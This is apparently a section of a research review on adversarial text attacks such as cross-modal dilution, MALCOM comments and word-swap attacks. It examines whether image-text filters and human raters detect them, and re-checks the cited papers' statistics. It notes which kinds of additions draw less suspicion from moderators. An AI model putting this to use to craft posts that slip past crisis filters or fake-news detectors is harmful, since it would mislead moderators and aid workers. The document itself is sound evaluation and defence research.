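*A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP* (2026) compares each image with a set of text prompts. For some prompts, the similarity clearly separates clean images from attacked ones under most types of attack. Images attacked with DeepFool and CW were the hardest to distinguish from clean images.

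A good match is weaker evidence than a bad one because an adversary can fake it. *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings* (2023) shows that small changes to an image or a sound can align its embedding with unrelated content. In *FoCLIP*, Chen and colleagues (2025) altered images to raise their CLIP score for chosen texts. They also found that such images react unusually to changes in their colour channels, which gives a filter another way to detect them.

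These methods mainly look for traces of altered images, whereas a cross-modal dilution leaves the photo unchanged and adds words that describe it. A filter that scored the whole post would have little evidence of an attack, since XMD's additions barely lower the text's correspondence with the photo. Scoring each sentence separately would be stricter, but it would also flag genuine sentences about things the photo doesn't show, such as how long someone has been waiting for help.

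## Whether human readers notice the additions

Even if an addition gets past a filter, a person such as a moderator or an aid worker may notice it. Researchers have tested this by asking people which of two altered texts is better, whether a text could be genuine, or whether a program has tampered with it. The wording of the question can affect the answer, because a reader can find a post odd and still agree that it could be real.

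### XMD against another generator

Verma and colleagues first compared XMD with the strongest alternative, GPT-2 fine-tuned on crisis posts. Five people saw each of 200 test posts in two versions, one with each method's addition, in random order. They rated how strongly they agreed that one version was more likely to be a real social media post, based on the text's quality and its relevance to the image.

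Most raters strongly preferred XMD's version for 32.1% of the posts and moderately preferred it for 46.4%. They were neutral on 12.2% and preferred GPT-2's version for 9.3%. These can't be shares of all 200 posts, because such shares would be multiples of 0.5%. The paper probably leaves out posts on which no answer had a majority, but it doesn't say how many there were. Even if half the posts were left out, most raters would still have preferred XMD's version for about 39% of all 200 posts and GPT-2's for about 5%.

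People clearly preferred XMD to a language model from 2019. But both versions contained generated text, so the preference doesn't show that either looked genuine. The question also combined text quality with relevance to the image, so it's unclear which of the two led people to prefer XMD.

### XMD against real posts

The second survey used 100 test posts, half with XMD's additions and half unaltered. Raters looked at five genuine posts, then rated the test posts in shuffled order, from 1 to 5, on whether each could be real. Three people rated each post. The unaltered posts averaged 3.61 and those with additions averaged 3.38.

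Verma and colleagues report a p-value of 0.24 for this gap, which means that a gap at least this large would occur 24% of the time if there were no real difference. They conclude that people judged the two kinds of post to be similar.

That p-value doesn't fit their other figures. The standard deviations are 0.53 for the original posts and 0.39 for the diluted ones. With 50 posts in each group, the test statistic would be:

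t = (3.61 − 3.38) / √(0.53²/50 + 0.39²/50) = 2.47

The p-value, recalculated from the published averages, would then be about 0.015. The paper does not report this figure. If it is right, raters did find the diluted posts less realistic.

The discrepancy may come from what counted as one observation, which the paper doesn't state. Whole-number ratings that average 3.38 must have a standard deviation of at least 0.48, so unless the published 0.39 is a misprint, each observation must have been an average of several ratings.

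Twelve observations per group would give a p-value of 0.24. Perhaps twelve people each rated 25 posts, which would produce the 300 ratings the survey needed. But each person would then have rated both kinds of post, so a test for two independent groups would be the wrong choice. Comparing each person's two averages would stop differences between strict and generous raters from hiding the effect.

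A better analysis accounts for differences between posts and between raters at the same time. *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models* (2026) takes this approach in a study where people rated how realistically a statement followed from a summary. Its statistical model has a separate baseline for each rater and each rewritten statement.

The gap between XMD's diluted posts and the originals is modest, even if it is real. If the posts' average ratings follow bell curves with the published standard deviations, a random diluted post would score lower than a random original about 64% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no gap.

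### Why a high p-value doesn't show that texts are equivalent

A p-value of 0.24, even if correct, would mean only that the data are compatible with no difference in how people rate the two kinds of post. In a small study, the same data are usually compatible with a sizeable difference too.

Ramshetty and colleagues draw a similar conclusion about XMAI, which inserts single words into captions. Five people rated the quality of each of 50 altered and 50 unaltered captions. The altered captions averaged 4.07 and the unaltered ones 4.12, a difference that was not statistically significant. In the abstract, they describe the altered captions as equivalent in quality to the originals.

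To support the claim that readers don't notice the additions, researchers would need an equivalence test. They first choose a margin, the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The test then has to rule out a difference larger than the margin in either direction. At the usual 5% error rate, the 90% confidence interval for the difference has to lie entirely within the margin.

These intervals are again calculated from the published averages and standard deviations:

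| Comparison with originals | Difference | p-value | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| XMD, 50 observations per group | 0.23 | 0.015 | 0.08 to 0.38 |
| XMD, 12 observations per group | 0.23 | 0.24 | −0.10 to 0.56 |
| XMAI, 50 observations per group | 0.05 | 0.48 | −0.07 to 0.17 |

With a margin of 0.2, XMAI would pass and XMD would fail under either count of observations. With a margin of 0.4, XMD would pass if the observations were 50 posts per group, even though the difference is statistically significant, which would mean that the difference is real but too small to matter.

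Researchers have to set the margin before they see the results, because the conclusion depends so much on it. For dilutions, they could measure how far ratings fall when a post gets an obviously off-topic addition, such as the football sentence, and use a fraction of that fall as the margin.

They would also need more posts. If ratings vary as much as in the XMD survey and the true difference is zero, a test with a margin of 0.2 needs about 93 posts per group for an 80% chance of success. If the true difference is 0.1, it needs about 270 per group.

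Ramshetty and colleagues also compared XMAI with CLARE, which alters captions without using the image. Five people judged each of 100 pairs of captions for quality and accuracy as descriptions of the image. A majority of raters preferred XMAI's caption in 63% of the pairs and CLARE's in 26%, while the rest were ties or had no clear majority. The comparison puts CLARE at a disadvantage because its changes aren't based on the image. In one example, it inserted "round" before "table" when the table wasn't round.

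### Telling generated comments from human ones

Le and colleagues asked people directly whether they could recognise comments written by MALCOM, their attack on fake-news detectors. They recruited over 100 people online and used comments on 187 news items about rumours:

| Task | Correct | Responses | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recognise a generated comment | 60.9% | 46 | 47% to 75% |
| Recognise a human comment | 58.2% | 55 | 45% to 71% |
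| Pick out the generated comment from a pair | 54.2% | 120 | 45% to 63% |

The intervals are calculated from the published results. The paper reports 56 responses for the second task, but its accuracy and test statistic both fit 32 correct answers out of 55.

None of the three results is significantly better than guessing, but the tests were too small to establish Le and colleagues' conclusion that telling the comments apart is very challenging. If people could recognise 60% of generated comments, a test with 46 responses would detect that ability only about 40% of the time. About 150 responses would raise the chance to 80%.

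Combining the first two tasks gives a different result, which suggests that readers do notice something. People were right in 60 of 101 cases, and guessing would do at least that well only about 4% of the time. This calculation treats every response as independent, although some people may have given several.

Human readers don't distinguish generated comments from human ones well enough to work as a filter. They called 61% of the generated comments machine-written, but also 42% of the human ones. If 1% of comments were malicious, only about 1.5% of the comments these readers flagged would be malicious.

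Tong and colleagues report that the model-written comments in CogniDir passed a human check 90.6% of the time. Pass rates were similar for all three types of deception, from 89.4% for emotional appeals to 92.1% for invented facts. The two annotators agreed well, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.72, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

Relevance was only one of the conditions for passing, so at least 90.6% of the comments were relevant, but the paper doesn't give a separate figure. The sample contained no human-written comments, so we can't tell whether genuine comments would have passed more or less often.

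### Spotting altered words

The largest of these studies, *How do humans perceive adversarial text?* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2023), surveyed 378 people about nine attacks that change individual words. Participants saw five altered and five unaltered reviews, one at a time, and said whether a person had written each one or a computer had altered it.

People suspected tampering in 60.3% of the altered reviews and 21.4% of the unaltered ones. When they suspected an altered review, they could point to 45% of the changed words. Even with the least noticeable attack, they suspected tampering 46.5% of the time.

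The two studies asked different questions, so this does not necessarily contradict the XMD survey. Dyrmishi and colleagues told people that a program might have replaced some words, which invites them to look for odd ones, while Verma and colleagues asked only whether a post could be real. Dilutions also add words without replacing any, and Dyrmishi and colleagues warn that people may perceive insertions differently from replacements.

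One of their results may apply to dilutions all the same. People also rated how clear each altered review was:

| Clarity of the altered review | Suspected of being altered |
|---|---|
| Not clear | 86.8% |
| Barely clear | 75.7% |
| Almost clear | 56.7% |
| Very clear | 25.5% |

People were only slightly more suspicious of altered reviews they found very clear than of unaltered ones. The same people judged both clarity and suspicion, so low clarity may have raised suspicion, suspicion may have lowered the clarity ratings, or both. Still, the result suggests that a clear sentence about a truck at the bridge would attract much less attention than XMD's "in my truck near tire".

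People suspected altered reviews less often when they saw grammar mistakes in them (44.6%) than when they saw none (73.0%). Perhaps they regard mistakes as a sign of a human writer. Generated text with perfect grammar won't necessarily look more genuine on social media.

When the survey also asked people to label the reviews, they correctly labeled 88.8% of the unaltered ones but only 71.9% of the altered ones. For reviews altered by BAE and CLARE, they were right 55.4% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing between two labels.

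### Text from newer language models

XMD and MALCOM predate the general-purpose models of 2025 and 2026, which write more fluently. In *Q-FAKER* (2025), four people rated sentences that a language model had written to mislead a classifier. On one dataset, these adversarial sentences scored 4.11 out of 5 for naturalness, compared with 3.93 for the originals. The raters gave the correct label to 82% of the adversarial sentences and 84% of the originals. Four raters are too few to show how readers in general would respond.

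*Effective faking of verbal deception detection with target-aligned adversarial attacks* (2025) reports a larger test. About three people rated each statement on how well it matched a summary of the event it described. Original statements averaged 3.89, and two sets of statements altered by a language model averaged 3.83 and 3.85. The paper cites the p-value of 0.697 as evidence that the altered statements were as realistic as the originals.

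A high p-value can't establish that, but the sample of almost 700 statements is more informative than the XMD survey. If the three groups were equal in size, the 90% interval for the larger gap would be about −0.05 to 0.17, so the altered statements would pass an equivalence test with a margin of 0.2 if the researchers had chosen that margin beforehand.

Language models can do better than people at rewriting statements realistically. In *Adversarial Attacks Reveal Divergent Deception Competence in Humans and Generative Language Models*, human rewrites averaged 3.15 for how realistically they followed from the summary, compared with 3.56 for the original statements. The language model's rewrites scored significantly higher than the human ones. The researchers then removed the 70 lowest-rated human rewrites, until the evidence of a difference from the originals was no longer strong. Because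 of this selection, the remaining human rewrites can't show how well people usually do.

These studies all concern rewritten text. None of them tests whether readers notice a new sentence added to a post with a photo.

### Whether automatic scores match readers' judgements

XMD did better than the trained GPT-2 on all the relevance and drift scores, and people also preferred it. But comparing two methods can't show which score reflects what people noticed. That would require comparing scores and ratings post by post, which Verma and colleagues don't report. With the data from their first survey, they could subtract GPT-2's score from XMD's for each post and check whether larger gaps go with stronger preferences for XMD.

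In *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021) asked people whether each of 400 word swaps preserved the meaning of a short passage. The share they accepted rose with the similarity of the two words and with the similarity of the two sentences.

A high sentence similarity score did not guarantee that readers would find the meaning preserved. BAE required a similarity of at least 0.936, but readers gave its swaps an average of only 1.85 on a seven-point scale for preserving meaning. BERT-Attack, a similar method that required only 0.2, averaged 2.55. Changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning with little effect on the sentence's embedding. Sim_corr, the correspondence score for dilutions, has a similar weakness.

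In *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models*, Michel, Li and colleagues (2019) compared three automatic scores with human ratings of altered French sentences. chrF, which counts shared runs of characters, matched the ratings better than the more widely used BLEU and METEOR. But the raters judged similarity of meaning, on a scale from 0 to 5 where a sentence with the same topic but a different meaning scores only 1. A good dilution would usually score 1, since it adds new information about the same subject. An automatic score that matches these ratings well could therefore measure topical coherence poorly.

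Other comparisons give weaker or mixed results. *The illusion of a perfect metric* (2025), a review of automatic measures of text quality, finds that studies often report inconsistent correlations with human judgements, or none. In *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), two similarity scores correlated only weakly with the ratings of seven students. In the survey by Dyrmishi and colleagues, an automatic grammar checker found mistakes in 17.7% of the altered reviews, whereas people said the attacks had introduced mistakes in 40.6%.

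Language models used as judges can also rate text too generously. In *Generating Adversarial Texts for Machine Translation via GRPO* (2026), rewritten sentences scored as high as the originals for naturalness, or slightly higher, on automatic measures that included ratings by a language model, but people found them somewhat less natural.

Some disagreement comes from the questions raters are asked. Morris and colleagues point out that raters tend to call two sentences similar if they share many words, even when the meanings differ. Hauser and colleagues highlighted the changed word because people who compare two long texts may overlook a small change.

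A test for dilutions would need a separate question for each score. Raters should compare the addition with the original text alone to check Sim_text, and with the photo alone to check Sim_img. A single rating of whether the whole post looks real would mix both kinds of relevance with fluency, so a low rating wouldn't show which was the problem.
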